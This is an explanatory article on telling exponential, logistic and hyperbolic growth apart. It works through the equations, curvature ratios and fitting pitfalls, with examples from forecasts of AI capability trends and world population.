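# Logistic, exponential and hyperbolic growth: telling them apart in technology and AI trends

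## What are exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth?

Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth are three ways a quantity can increase over time. In exponential growth, the quantity doubles at regular intervals. In logistic growth, it grows nearly exponentially at first and then levels off at a fixed maximum. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula goes to infinity at a finite date. Much of the theory comes from the study of populations, and forecasters now fit the same curves to technology, including AI.

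Logistic, exponential and hyperbolic curves look very different when plotted in full. But a forecaster usually has only the early part, and a few rising points may fit all three equally well.

A current example is the time horizon of an AI system, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits an exponential to these horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve and forecast a plateau in the near future. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released did not follow that curve. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted a hyperbola with a third of the exponential's squared error. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*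 fitted four curves to the same data and found that they matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential reached a horizon of 125 years of work in mid-2032 on average, an accelerating curve reached it at the end of 2029, and the curve with a ceiling almost never did.

Each of the three patterns comes from a rule that relates how fast a quantity grows to its current level. Below, x is the quantity, t is time and x' is the rate at which x changes. The relative growth rate, g, is x'/x. A town of 50,000 that gains 1,000 people a year has a g of 2% a year.

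### Exponential growth

The rule is

x' = rx

with r constant. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, give the usual reason for it in a population: the number of children is proportional to the number of parents. Crowding does not slow anyone down, and numbers do not help anyone either.

Dividing by x gives g = r, so the relative growth rate never changes. Since x'/x is also the slope of ln x, the logarithm of x rises in a straight line, ln x = ln x0 + rt, where x0 is the starting level. Undoing the logarithm gives

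x = x0 e^(rt)

The quantity doubles when e^(rt) = 2, which takes a time of ln 2/r, or about 0.693/r. At 10% a year, it doubles in 6.9 years, whatever its starting size.

### Logistic growth

Here the rule has a brake in it:

x' = rx(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling, and p = x/K is the fraction of it that the quantity has reached. The bracket is the fraction remaining. In a population, competition for scarce resources slows growth. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the curve in 1838. *Pearl-Verhulst logistic process*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, says that hardly anyone used it until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it in 1920.

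The relative growth rate of a logistic curve is g = r(1 − p), where p is the level as a fraction of the ceiling K. This rate falls linearly as the level rises, from r near the bottom to zero at the ceiling, so the curve has no truly exponential phase. At a tenth of the ceiling, g is already a tenth below r. Absolute growth equals rK·p(1 − p), which increases until p is one half and then decreases. The date of that maximum is the inflection point, t0.

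Textbooks usually solve the equation with partial fractions. Bradley (2007), in *Verhulst's logistic curve*, has a shorter way, which is to follow the ratio of free places to occupied ones:

R = (K − x)/x = K/x − 1

Its rate of change is −Kx'/x². Putting in the rule for x' turns this into −r(K/x − 1), which is just −rR. The ratio therefore decays exponentially, like a radioactive sample. It passes 1 at t0, when half the places are full, so R = e^(−r(t − t0)). Since x = K/(1 + R),

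x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Suppose x starts at 1, has a ceiling of 10, and initially grows at 10% a year. Since p starts at 0.1, r must be 0.10/0.9, or 11.1% a year. The ratio R starts at 9 and takes (ln 9)/r, or 19.8 years, to fall to 1.

### Hyperbolic growth

Now replace the brake with an accelerator:

x' = ax^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero

In hyperbolic growth, the relative growth rate, g = ax^ε, rises with the level x. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied this rule to world population in *Doomsday* (1960), reasoning that people form a coalition against nature that becomes more effective as it grows. Ecologists call a similar feedback the Allee effect, in which individuals of a species do better when more of them are around.

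To solve the equation, Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, collect everything with x on one side and everything with t on the other:

x^(−(1+ε)) dx = a dt

Integrating gives −x^(−ε)/ε = at + C. The left side is negative for any positive x and approaches zero as x grows without limit. The right side climbs steadily, so it must get to zero at some definite date. With the name ts for that date, the equation becomes x^(−ε) = εa(ts − t), or

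x = 1/[εa(ts − t)]^(1/ε)

This has the form A/(ts − t)^q, with q = 1/ε. Putting it back into g = ax^ε gives a very handy result:

g = 1/(ε(ts − t))

The time left is thus 1/(εg). A quantity that now grows at 10% a year has 10 years left if ε is 1, 20 years if ε is 0.5 and 100 years if ε is 0.1. Johansen and Sornette stress in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) that any positive ε, however small, produces a singularity. At ε = 0 the singularity disappears and growth is exponential again. In practice, as Hüsler and Sornette point out, a hyperbola with a small enough ε looks just like an exponential over a limited stretch.

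The infinity is not a literal forecast. Hüsler and Sornette read the singularity date, ts, as a sign that the system is moving towards a different regime, and they complain that demographers who mocked the population hyperbola missed this. Their reading is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it also removes most of the date's apparent predictive value, because the curve must fail somewhere before ts and can't be used to predict what follows.

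Hyperbolic growth can also come from feedback between two quantities. Hüsler and Sornette built an economic model in which population and technology each grow at most exponentially when the other is held constant, but run to infinity together when both can grow. In a simplified version, technology A and population L follow A' = AL and L' = AL. Each grows exponentially if the other is constant. When both vary, they always gain the same amount, so if they start equal they stay equal, and A' = A², which is the hyperbolic rule with ε = 1.

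A rising ceiling can also produce hyperbolic growth. Johansen and Sornette use a version of the logistic equation, x' = rx(K − x), and let K rise with x, because a larger population develops farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If K is proportional to x^δ, with δ greater than 1, the −x term soon becomes negligible and x' is roughly proportional to x^(1+δ). This result requires growth to depend on the absolute room left, K − x. In the equation given earlier, growth depends on the free fraction, 1 − x/K, which cannot exceed 1, so g cannot exceed r however fast the ceiling rises.

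### Doublings that keep getting shorter

For the simple hyperbola, with ε = 1, the level doubles whenever the time left halves, so the next doubling takes half of what remains. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) gives an illustrative curve that ends in 2078, with a doubling time of 540 years in AD 1000, 490 years in 1100 and 40 years in 2000. Nielsen thinks it misleading to quote doubling times for anything but an exponential, because the figure is immediately out of date. That is true of any single figure, but a doubling time that shrinks in exact proportion to the time left identifies the growth as hyperbolic.

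For any ε, x doubles whenever the time left shrinks to 2^(−ε) of what it was, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before.

The argument also runs backwards. Suppose that a quantity doubles in 4 months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time. The doublings last 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the first n of them take

4(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 4(1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) = 40(1 − 0.9^n) months

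As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero and the total time for n doublings approaches 40 months. The first ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, take about 26 months, and the first twenty, roughly a millionfold increase, take about 35. The remaining doublings, infinitely many, all happen in the last five months. If the doubling time had stayed at 4 months, the quantity would have grown only 1,024-fold by month 40.

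To get the curve itself, note that the time left after n doublings is 40 × 0.9^n, while the level is 2^n times the start. Eliminating n gives

x = x0/(1 − t/40)^q, with q = ln 2/ln(1/0.9) = 6.58

which is a hyperbola with an ε of about 0.15. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used this 10% rule in one branch of their AI 2027 model. The blogger and computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out what it entails: the infinity always comes at the first doubling time divided by the reduction, here 4/0.1, whatever the starting level. A quantity that began a trillion times smaller would become infinite in the same month.

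The fixed fraction matters because doubling times can keep shrinking without the quantity ever becoming infinite. If the nth doubling takes 4/n months, the doublings take 4, 2, 4/3, 1 and 4/5 months, and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the quantity accelerates forever but is finite at every date. "Superexponential" is the general word for growth with a rising g and, as titotal notes, does not name a particular curve.

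### The three curves side by side

In the table, all three curves start at level 1 with a relative growth rate of 10% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, and the hyperbolic curve has ε = 1, so its singularity comes at year 10.

| Year | Logistic: level | Logistic: g | Exponential: level | Exponential: g | Hyperbola: level | Hyperbola: g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 10.0% |
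| 2 | 1.22 | 9.8% | 1.22 | 10% | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.48 | 9.5% | 1.49 | 10% | 1.67 | 16.7% |
| 6 | 1.78 | 9.1% | 1.82 | 10% | 2.50 | 25.0% |
| 8 | 2.13 | 8.7% | 2.23 | 10% | 5.00 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 2.52 | 8.3% | 2.72 | 10% | infinite | infinite |
| 20 | 5.06 | 5.5% | 7.39 | 10% | – | – |
| 40 | 9.04 | 1.1% | 54.6 | 10% | – | – |

After two years the three curves are within 3% of one another, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. After eight years the hyperbola is well above the other two, but the logistic curve is still less than 5% below the exponential.

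On a plain plot of x against time, all three curves bend upward through the first eight years. The logistic curve keeps bending upward until its inflection point near year 20. A hyperbola plotted over a long period looks almost flat and then almost vertical, but Nielsen argues that there is no moment when something changed, though people are tempted to look for one. The rule of growth is the same throughout, and the apparent corner moves when the axes are rescaled.

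The curves are easier to compare on a log plot, which shows the logarithm of x, because the slope is g. The exponential is a straight line. The logistic curve bends downward from the start, long before its inflection point, and the hyperbola bends upward.

The third useful plot shows 1/x against time. For the simple hyperbola, it is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity date. In the example, 1/x starts at 1, falls by 0.2 every two years and reaches zero in year 10. For the exponential, 1/x is e^(−t/10), which decays towards zero but never reaches it. For the logistic curve, 1/x is 0.1 + 0.9e^(−t/9), which also decays, but towards 1/K instead of zero.

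The reciprocal plot has two limitations. First, a hyperbola gives a straight line only if ε is 1. Otherwise the quantity to plot is 1/x^ε, and ε is seldom known in advance. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 1/x falls to about 1% of its starting value after 20 months, compared with 3% for a steady four-month doubling, and both plots look like curves sinking towards zero. Second, a logistic curve's ceiling, K, appears only as the small constant 1/K. If the ceiling is 10 times the starting value of x, this constant is a tenth of the starting value of 1/x, but at 1,000 times it is only a thousandth, and early data would have to be extremely precise to show it.

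## Can a logistic curve look hyperbolic over a short stretch?

A plain logistic curve, one that rises from zero rather than from a constant floor, can't look hyperbolic on a log plot. It always bends downward there, while a hyperbola always bends upward. With perfect data, you could tell them apart over even a very short stretch.

People still confuse logistic and hyperbolic curves. On a plain plot, both bend upward until the logistic curve reaches its inflection point. On a log plot, noise can hide which way a short series bends. Some forecasters also fit a hyperbola plus a constant, which can closely match a logistic curve for a while and still produce a singularity date.

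### The bend on a log plot

The slope of a log plot is g, so its bend, (ln x)'', is the rate at which g changes, g'. For a logistic curve, g = r(1 − p), which means that g' = −rp'. Dividing the logistic rule by K gives p' = rp(1 − p), and therefore

g' = −r²p(1 − p) = −g²p/(1 − p)

The last step replaces r with g/(1 − p). Since p lies between 0 and 1, the result is always negative. For the hyperbola x = A/(ts − t)^q, g is q/(ts − t), and

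g' = q/(ts − t)² = g²/q

which is always positive. Take a quantity growing at 10% a year. If it is on a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is falling by about 0.11 percentage points a year. On a simple hyperbola, with q = 1, the growth rate is rising by a full percentage point a year.

Both formulas contain g², and dividing by it leaves a pure number that does not depend on the units of x or t. This is the idea behind the curvature ratio:

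S = x·x''/(x')²

Since x' = gx, the second derivative is x'' = g'x + gx' = (g' + g²)x. Substituting both into the definition gives S = 1 + g'/g². The three curves then have these values:

- logistic: S = 1 − p/(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)
- exponential: S = 1
- hyperbola: S = 1 + 1/q

A logistic curve has S = 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, at a tenth of its ceiling, 0.67 at a quarter, and zero at the inflection point. The simple hyperbola has S = 2 throughout, and the hyperbola with q = 6.58, whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last, has S = 1.15. S never rises above 1 on a logistic curve or falls below 1 on a hyperbola of this form.

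Epidemiologists also estimate the curvature ratio S, as the exponent in a growth rule. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, use the rule x' = ax^m for the early phase of an outbreak, where x is the cumulative number of cases. Differentiating gives x'' = amx^(m−1)x', and substituting this into the definition of S gives S = m. Chowell and Viboud report values of m above 0.85 for a plague epidemic in Bombay in 1905, and an average of about 0.6 across district-level Ebola outbreaks in West Africa. Many outbreaks therefore bend downward on a log plot from early on, well before they appear to be levelling off.

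### The bend on a plain plot

A plain plot bends upward when x'' is positive. S has the same sign as x'', so the plain plot bends upward when S is above 0, while the log plot does so only when S is above 1. A logistic curve below its inflection point has an S between 0 and 1, so it bends upward on the plain plot and downward on the log plot.

An upward bend on a plain plot thus excludes a straight line and the second half of a logistic curve, and very little else.

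### How noise hides the direction

Suppose that the data cover a window of length w, and draw a straight line on the log plot between the two ends. Near the middle of the window, ln x is roughly a parabola with second derivative g', so the curve departs from the line by about g'w²/8 at its widest. Writing G for gw, the total growth in ln x across the window, the departure is about

- G²p/(8(1 − p)) above the line, for a logistic curve
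- G²/(8q) below the line, for a hyperbola

Over one doubling, G is 0.69 and G² is 0.48. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling departs from the line by 0.7%, and at a hundredth of its ceiling by 0.06%. The simple hyperbola departs by 6%, which would be detectable in decent data, but the hyperbola with q = 6.58 departs by only 0.9%. If each measurement is off by 2 or 3%, you can't tell from a few points covering one doubling whether the growth rate is rising or falling. The departure increases with the square of G, so the bend over four doublings is about sixteen times as large as the bend over one. More points also help, because their errors partly cancel.

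*Mathematics of Predicting Growth*, from 2015, gives another way to see the difficulty. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) puts the curves into one family, in which the relative growth rate is a straight-line function of the level:

g = a + bx

Growth is logistic if b is negative and exponential if b is zero. If b is positive, the quantity runs to infinity at a finite date, and it follows the simple hyperbola exactly when a = 0. The long-run forecast depends on the sign of b, but when a logistic curve is at a hundredth of its ceiling, bx is only a hundredth the size of a. To detect bx, a forecaster would have to measure a growth rate of 10% a year to better than a tenth of a percentage point. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) similarly attributes the poor record of S-shaped forecasts to how little information growth-phase data contain about the later slowdown.

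Fitting software runs into the same problem. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), a standard algorithm failed to converge on simulated points between −5 and 0, to the left of the inflection point. With points up to 2, it converged, but its estimates of the parameter of interest ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 across simulations. With points up to 3, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Generating more points over the same interval narrowed the range of estimates where the algorithm already converged, but did not make it converge where it had failed.

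Hyperbolas are no easier to fit. Johansen and Sornette found that direct fits to their historical series were "highly degenerate", with many different solutions whose typical errors differed by a few percent at most. They instead chose the singularity date, ts, beforehand and checked whether ln x plotted against ln(ts − t) gave a straight line. This makes the fit stable, but it assumes the singularity date, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

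A bend too small to see can still ruin a forecast. Chowell and Viboud simulated 500 outbreaks with m = 0.96, which is the curvature ratio of a logistic curve at about 4% of its ceiling. They fitted an exponential to the first 15 days and forecast the next 15, and the forecasts soon drifted away from the simulated outbreaks. The arithmetic is easy to follow without the random noise. With one initial case and their growth constant of 0.4 a day, the solution is

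x = (1 + 0.016t)^25

This gives 216 cases on day 15 and about 18,000 on day 30. An exponential through the values on days 0 and 15 grows another 216-fold by day 30, to about 47,000, which is 2.6 times as many.

### A hyperbola with a free constant

So far the hyperbola has had to approach zero in the distant past. Allowing it to approach some other level instead adds a constant, c:

x = c + k/(ts − t)

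Changing the constant c only moves the hyperbola up or down on a linear plot, but it changes the hyperbola's shape on a log plot, because logarithms depend on where zero is. If c is free to vary, the hyperbola can match the level, slope and second derivative of a logistic curve at any date before the inflection point.

To find the match, write T for the time left, ts − t. The slope of the hyperbola is k/T² and its second derivative is 2k/T³, so x''/x' = 2/T. For the logistic curve,

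x''/x' = g + g'/g = r(1 − p) − rp = r(1 − 2p)

Setting the two equal gives the time to the matched singularity:

T = 2/(r(1 − 2p))

Matching the slope gives k = x'T², and matching the level gives c = x − x'T, which simplifies to −x/(1 − 2p).

Far below the ceiling, p is nearly zero and T is about 2/r. The quantity doubles every 0.693/r, so the matched hyperbola reaches infinity after about 2.9 doubling times (2/0.693), even though the underlying logistic curve never exceeds its ceiling.

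For the logistic curve that starts at 1 with a ceiling of 10, r is 1/9 a year and p is 0.1 at year 0. The matching hyperbola has its singularity at year 18/0.8, or 22.5. The slope at year 0 is 0.1, so k is 0.1 × 22.5², or about 50.6, and c is −1.25.

| Year | Logistic curve | Matched hyperbola | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.353 | 0.308 | −13% |
| −4 | 0.665 | 0.660 | −0.7% |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
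| 4 | 1.477 | 1.486 | +0.6% |
| 8 | 2.128 | 2.241 | +5% |
| 15 | 3.70 | 5.50 | +48% |
| 20 | 5.06 | 19.0 | +275% |

Between years −4 and 4 the quantity more than doubles, and the curves stay within 1% of each other. Fitting over the whole window, instead of matching at one date, can bring them even closer.

This doesn't contradict the result for log plots. For a hyperbola with a free constant, the curvature ratio is no longer fixed at 2. It becomes

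S = 2x/(x − c)

With c = −1.25 and x = 1, this is 2/2.25, or 0.89, the same as for the logistic curve. Whenever c is less than −x, the curve bends downward on a log plot at that date. It will bend upward later, as it nears the singularity implied by its formula, but the data so far show no upward bend.

The size of the fitted constant, c, is therefore worth checking. When Johansen and Sornette allowed a free constant in their fit to world population from year 0 to 1998, c came out at about zero and q at around 1.9, and the fitted curve had a curvature ratio of about 1.5. A fit is much weaker evidence of acceleration when c is negative and as large in magnitude as the current level.

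Other smooth growth curves can match a hyperbola in the same way. Tabachnikov (1996) recalls in *On Zeroes of the Schwarzian Derivative* that, at each point of a smooth one-to-one map, exactly one projective function (a ratio of two linear expressions) has the same value, slope and second derivative. A hyperbola with a free constant is such a ratio. Its three adjustable numbers allow it to meet these three conditions, so agreement on level, slope and curvature is no evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

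### Where the match breaks down

The third derivative is where the difference appears. Differentiating x'' = r(1 − 2p)x' once more gives, for the logistic curve,

x''' = r²(1 − 6p + 6p²)x'

The general formula for derivatives of a logistic curve in *Triple Helix synergy and patent dynamics. Cross country compartison* (2024) gives the same result. The hyperbola's third derivative is 6k/T⁴. Putting in the matched values of k and T turns this into

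x''' = 1.5r²(1 − 2p)²x' = r²(1.5 − 6p + 6p²)x'

The terms in p are identical, and the hyperbola's third derivative is larger by r²x'/2, wherever on the logistic curve the match takes place. After a time s, the gap between the curves is therefore close to

(r²x'/2)·s³/6 = r²x's³/12

In the example, this formula gives a gap of about 0.007 four years before or after the match. The actual gaps are 0.005 before and 0.010 after. Because the gap grows with the cube of s, doubling the window makes the gap about eight times as large.

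The limiting case, far below the ceiling, has a very neat form. There the logistic curve is practically the exponential e^u, where u = rt, and the matched hyperbola is

(2 + u)/(2 − u)

The hyperbola stays within about 3% of the exponential while the quantity grows fourfold, from one doubling before the match (0.485 instead of 0.5) to one doubling after it (2.06 instead of 2). Two doublings after the match, the hyperbola gives 5.5 instead of 4, and at u = 2 it is infinite.

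The resemblance holds only over short windows. Extended backward, the matched hyperbola reaches zero at u = −2, about 2.9 doublings before the match, and is negative before that. A population or a computing budget can't be negative, so anyone with a long enough record can rule out the hyperbola from the early data alone, without waiting for the singularity.

### A singularity date that moves away

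The match at year 0 put the singularity at year 22.5. A forecaster who repeats the exercise later gets another date. Since ts = t + T, the date changes at a rate of

1 + 4p(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)² = 1/(1 − 2p)²

years per year. This is never less than 1, so the singularity recedes at least as fast as time passes. For the same logistic curve, the dates are as follows.

| Year of the match | Fraction of the ceiling | Matched singularity | Years away |
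|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4% | year 9 | 19 |
| 0 | 10% | year 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 16% | year 32 | 27 |
| 10 | 25% | year 46 | 36 |
| 15 | 37% | year 84 | 69 |

At a logistic curve's inflection point, the matched hyperbola is a straight line and its singularity is infinitely far off. For a true exponential with growth rate r, the matched hyperbola's singularity is always a time 2/r after the point of matching.

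A singularity date that keeps moving later is a warning, but it does not prove that growth is logistic or exponential. The added-constant form fixes q at 1, and the matched date also recedes for a real hyperbola with a larger q. For such a curve, x''/x' is (q + 1) divided by the time left until the true singularity, so the matched singularity is only 2/(q + 1) as far away as the true one. With q = 6.58 and 40 months left, the match gives 10.6 months, and the matched date moves later by about 0.74 months per month. The matched date moves more slowly than the calendar for these hyperbolas, at the same rate for an exponential, and faster for a logistic curve. Measuring that speed requires estimating the third derivative, which short and noisy records rarely allow.

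### The singularity on a Tuesday

Cam Pedersen used this form of hyperbola in a half-joking 2026 blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, to date the singularity to the millisecond, in 2034. Pedersen fitted c + k/(ts − t) to five series: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test for language models), tokens of model output per dollar, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by the Copilot assistant, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour posted to the preprint server arXiv over the preceding 12 months. Each series had its own c and k, but all five shared one ts.

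When Pedersen minimised the total error, the best singularity date was always the latest one the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is nearly a straight line, and a straight line fit most of the data better than a curve. Pedersen then checked each series separately, and only the count of papers had a best fit at a finite date. The 2034 date therefore depends on how often researchers write about emergence, as Pedersen acknowledges. After a reader found errors in three MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the date did not change.

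The test doesn't justify the post's claim that the paper count is "actually going hyperbolic". It compares a hyperbola with a straight line, so it detects an upward bend on a plot with linear axes. An exponential or the early part of a logistic curve would also pass. If the match were at the beginning of 2026, an exponential with a doubling time of 2.8 years would produce a singularity eight years ahead. Pedersen acknowledges that the count may turn out to be logistic as the hype saturates, but the post includes no exponential or logistic fit for comparison.

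Its conclusion that the other measures show machines "improving at a constant rate" is weaker still. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The MMLU scores are close to their maximum, and a search for future singularities can't distinguish a series that is levelling off from a straight one. Both fit best when the singularity is as far away as possible. The Copilot series has only two data points, and for any ts there is a hyperbola that passes exactly through both.

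## Which S-shaped curves outpace exponential growth before they level off?

A plain logistic curve never outpaces exponential growth, because its relative growth rate, g, falls from the start. Other S-curves can outpace it for a while, because their g can rise before it falls. This can happen when a curve starts from a level above zero, rises through many powers of ten, includes a process that speeds growth up as well as one that slows it down, or consists of smaller S-curves that follow one another. While g is rising, the log plot bends upward and the curvature ratio, S, is above 1, even though the quantity will eventually level off.

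### A logistic rise on a floor

Suppose that a firm sells a steady amount of an old product while a new one spreads. Fisher and Pry, as Tsoularis (2001) recounts in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*, successfully described the spread of many new products with a logistic curve. The firm's total sales are then a floor, b, plus a logistic curve:

x = b + Kp, with p' = rp(1 − p)

K is now the height of the climb above the floor, and p is the fraction of the climb completed. Differentiating gives x' = rKp(1 − p) and x'' = r²Kp(1 − p)(1 − 2p). With B for b/K, the level is K(B + p), and

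S = x·x''/(x')² = (B + p)(1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p))

Growth is superexponential while S is above 1, which means while (B + p)(1 − 2p) is greater than p(1 − p). Multiplying out and collecting terms turns this into p² + 2Bp − B < 0, and the quadratic formula gives

p < −B + √(B² + B)

A logistic curve that rises from a floor above zero grows faster than exponentially at first. If the floor is a tenth of the height of the climb from floor to ceiling, growth is superexponential for the first 23% of the climb. If the floor is a hundredth of that height, growth is superexponential for the first 9%. A logistic curve without a floor is never superexponential.

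The stretch looks longer on a log plot than those percentages suggest. The log plot switches from bending upward to bending downward at K√(B² + B), or √(b(b + K)). This level is the geometric mean of the floor and the final level, so it is exactly halfway up the log plot. With B = 0.1, the quantity grows 3.3-fold before the switch and another 3.3-fold after it. With B = 0.01, it grows tenfold in each half. The average score on a four-option test, with a guessing floor of 25%, would bend upward on a log plot until it reached 50%.

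Within this stretch there is a point where the curve matches a simple hyperbola, A/(ts − t), in level, slope and second derivative. A simple hyperbola has S = 2, and setting S to 2 in the formula above leaves B − 2Bp − p = 0, so

p = B/(1 + 2B)

The time left until the matched hyperbola reaches its singularity is 1/g, which equals (B + p)/(rp(1 − p)). Substituting this value of p simplifies it to 2(1 + 2B)/r. For B = 0.1, p is 1/12 and the time left is 2.4/r.

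The logistic curve's own inflection point, when it is growing fastest in absolute terms, is ln((1 − p)/p)/r away, or ln(1 + 1/B)/r. For B = 0.1 this is (ln 11)/r, or about 2.4/r, which is almost exactly when the hyperbola becomes infinite. This agreement is a coincidence of the particular floor, so the singularity date is not a reliable estimate of the inflection point. With B = 0.01, the singularity is 2.04/r away and the inflection point is 4.6/r away. With B = 1, they are 6/r and 0.7/r away.

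The table uses a floor of 10, a climb of 100 and an r of 10% a year, and counts years from the match.

| Year | Logistic on a floor | Its g | Simple hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 11.2 | 1.1% | 10.0 |
| −10 | 13.2 | 2.4% | 12.9 |
| 0 | 18.3 | 4.2% | 18.3 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 4.9% | 23.2 |
| 10 | 29.8 | 5.3% | 31.4 |
| 15 | 38.9 | 5.3% | 48.9 |
| 20 | 50.2 | 4.8% | 110 |
| 24 | 60.1 | 4.2% | infinite |

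From year −10 to year 5, the quantity grows by about three quarters, its growth rate doubles, and the S-shaped curve and the hyperbola stay within about 2% of each other. A hyperbola needs a large negative constant to match a plain logistic curve, so such a constant is a sign that the growth is really logistic. Here the constant is zero, so checking it doesn't help tell the two curves apart.

Subtracting a known floor before taking logarithms removes the false acceleration. The result is a plain logistic curve, which bends downward throughout on a log scale. Subtracting too little leaves some of the false acceleration.

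### A logistic rise in the logarithm

A quantity can also move from one plateau to another that is hundreds or thousands of times higher. If improvements multiply, it is natural to let the logarithm follow the S-curve. Call the lower plateau L and the upper one H, and write M for ln(H/L):

ln x = ln L + MP, with P' = rP(1 − P)

The relative growth rate is the slope of ln x, so g = rMP(1 − P). It increases until P is one half and then falls. The log plot therefore bends upward for the first half of the climb, up to the geometric mean of the two plateaus, just as it does for a logistic curve on a floor. The curvature ratio is

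S = 1 + g'/g² = 1 + (1 − 2P)/(MP(1 − P))

The growth rate g of a logistic curve added to a constant floor never exceeds r, however large the total rise. If the logarithm of the quantity follows a logistic curve instead, g peaks at rM/4, where M is the natural log of the factor by which the quantity grows. This peak has no upper limit, because M can be arbitrarily large. For a rise from 1 to 10,000, M is 9.2. With r at 10% a year, growth speeds up from almost nothing to 23% a year by the time the quantity reaches 100, and then slows.

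A linear-scale plot shows the slowdown very late. The curve keeps bending upward until S reaches zero, which in this example happens at a level of about 4,100. After its relative growth rate peaks, the quantity therefore grows another 41-fold while the curve still looks like a take-off.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil points out rises of this sort in charts of information technologies. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he describes growth that accelerates when a new approach arrives, levels off as that approach nears its limits, and accelerates again with the next one. Growth in the first half of such a step really is superexponential, so someone with only that data could easily fit a hyperbola to it. For the rise from 1 to 10,000, the curve matches a simple hyperbola at a level of 2.4. That hyperbola puts the singularity 1.2/r later, but the growth rate peaks 2.2/r later.

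### Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling

The simplest way to stop a hyperbola is to give it the logistic brake:

x' = ax²(1 − x/K)

With p for x/K again, the relative growth rate is aKp(1 − p), which peaks when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Absolute growth is aK²p²(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is proportional to 2p − 3p², which is zero at p = 2/3, so the inflection point comes at two thirds of the ceiling instead of half. The curvature ratio is

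S = (2 − 3p)/(1 − p)

It starts at 2, like that of a simple hyperbola, passes 1 at half the ceiling and reaches zero at two thirds.

To find the dates, separate the variables and split the fraction:

dp/(p²(1 − p)) = (1/p² + 1/p + 1/(1 − p)) dp = aK dt

Integrating gives −1/p + ln(p/(1 − p)) = aKt + C. While p is small, the first term dominates and the curve is practically a hyperbola.

Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling can be modelled as dx/dt = ax²(1 − x/K). If x starts at 1, the ceiling K is 100 and initial growth is 10% a year, then a is about 0.101. Without the ceiling, x would become infinite at year 10. With it, x reaches 10 at year 9.1, 50 at year 10.2 and 90 at year 10.5. Relative growth peaks at about 250% a year, when x is 50. Nearly all the doublings happen before that peak, while the log plot bends upward, compared with only half for a logistic curve that rises from a constant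 floor.

The fitted singularity date is about two months off the peak in relative growth, and would be less than three days off with a ceiling of 10,000. A singularity date can therefore be a good estimate of when acceleration ends, provided that growth is hyperbolic until then. If the date is calculated from a logistic curve on a floor, it may be much too early or much too late.

This equation belongs to the hyperlogistic family, which Blumberg introduced because the plain logistic curve always has its inflection point at half the ceiling:

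x' = rx^α(1 − x/K)^γ

Tsoularis gives the inflection point as αK/(α + γ), which is again 2K/3 for α = 2 and γ = 1. Relative growth, the growth rate divided by x, is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^γ. It rises at first only if α is above 1, in which case it peaks at p = (α − 1)/(α − 1 + γ).

Richards's generalised logistic family also has a movable inflection point, but it never accelerates on a log plot. Its equation is

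x' = rx(1 − (x/K)^β)

and its relative growth rate, r(1 − p^β), falls for every positive β. Richards developed it for plant growth. With β = 5 the inflection comes at about 70% of the ceiling, later than in the accelerating curve above, and yet growth slows from the beginning. A late inflection point is therefore no evidence of acceleration.

World population is the usual example of hyperbolic growth that slows. *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (2012) credits Peschel and Mende with applying the hyperlogistic equation to this case and reports a reasonably good fit. In a variant where the slowing depends on past rather than current population, the population can overshoot the ceiling and then fall.

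### A succession of S-curves

A new technology often replaces an old one before the old one has fully levelled off. If the nth technology follows a logistic curve with ceiling Kn and inflection date tn, the shape of the sum of these curves depends on how the ceilings and dates are spaced.

Suppose that each ceiling is c times the last, that the inflection dates are D years apart and that all the curves have the same r. Moving forward by D years then turns every curve into a copy of its predecessor, scaled up by c. The total satisfies

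x(t + D) = c·x(t)

so it is exponential on average, with a growth rate of (ln c)/D. The calculation assumes a long series of stages and needs r to be larger than (ln c)/D. Otherwise the early tails of future technologies would swamp the present one.

Particle accelerators fit this description well. According to *Big and Small* (Ekers, 2009), each accelerator technology since 1930 increased energy exponentially until it reached a ceiling and a new technology took over. The envelope of these curves was also exponential, rising by a factor of 10^10 in 60 years, a growth rate of 38% a year or a doubling every 1.8 years. Radio telescopes followed the same pattern, becoming about 100,000 times more sensitive after 1940. In the 1980s, astronomers moved from huge single dishes to arrays of smaller ones.

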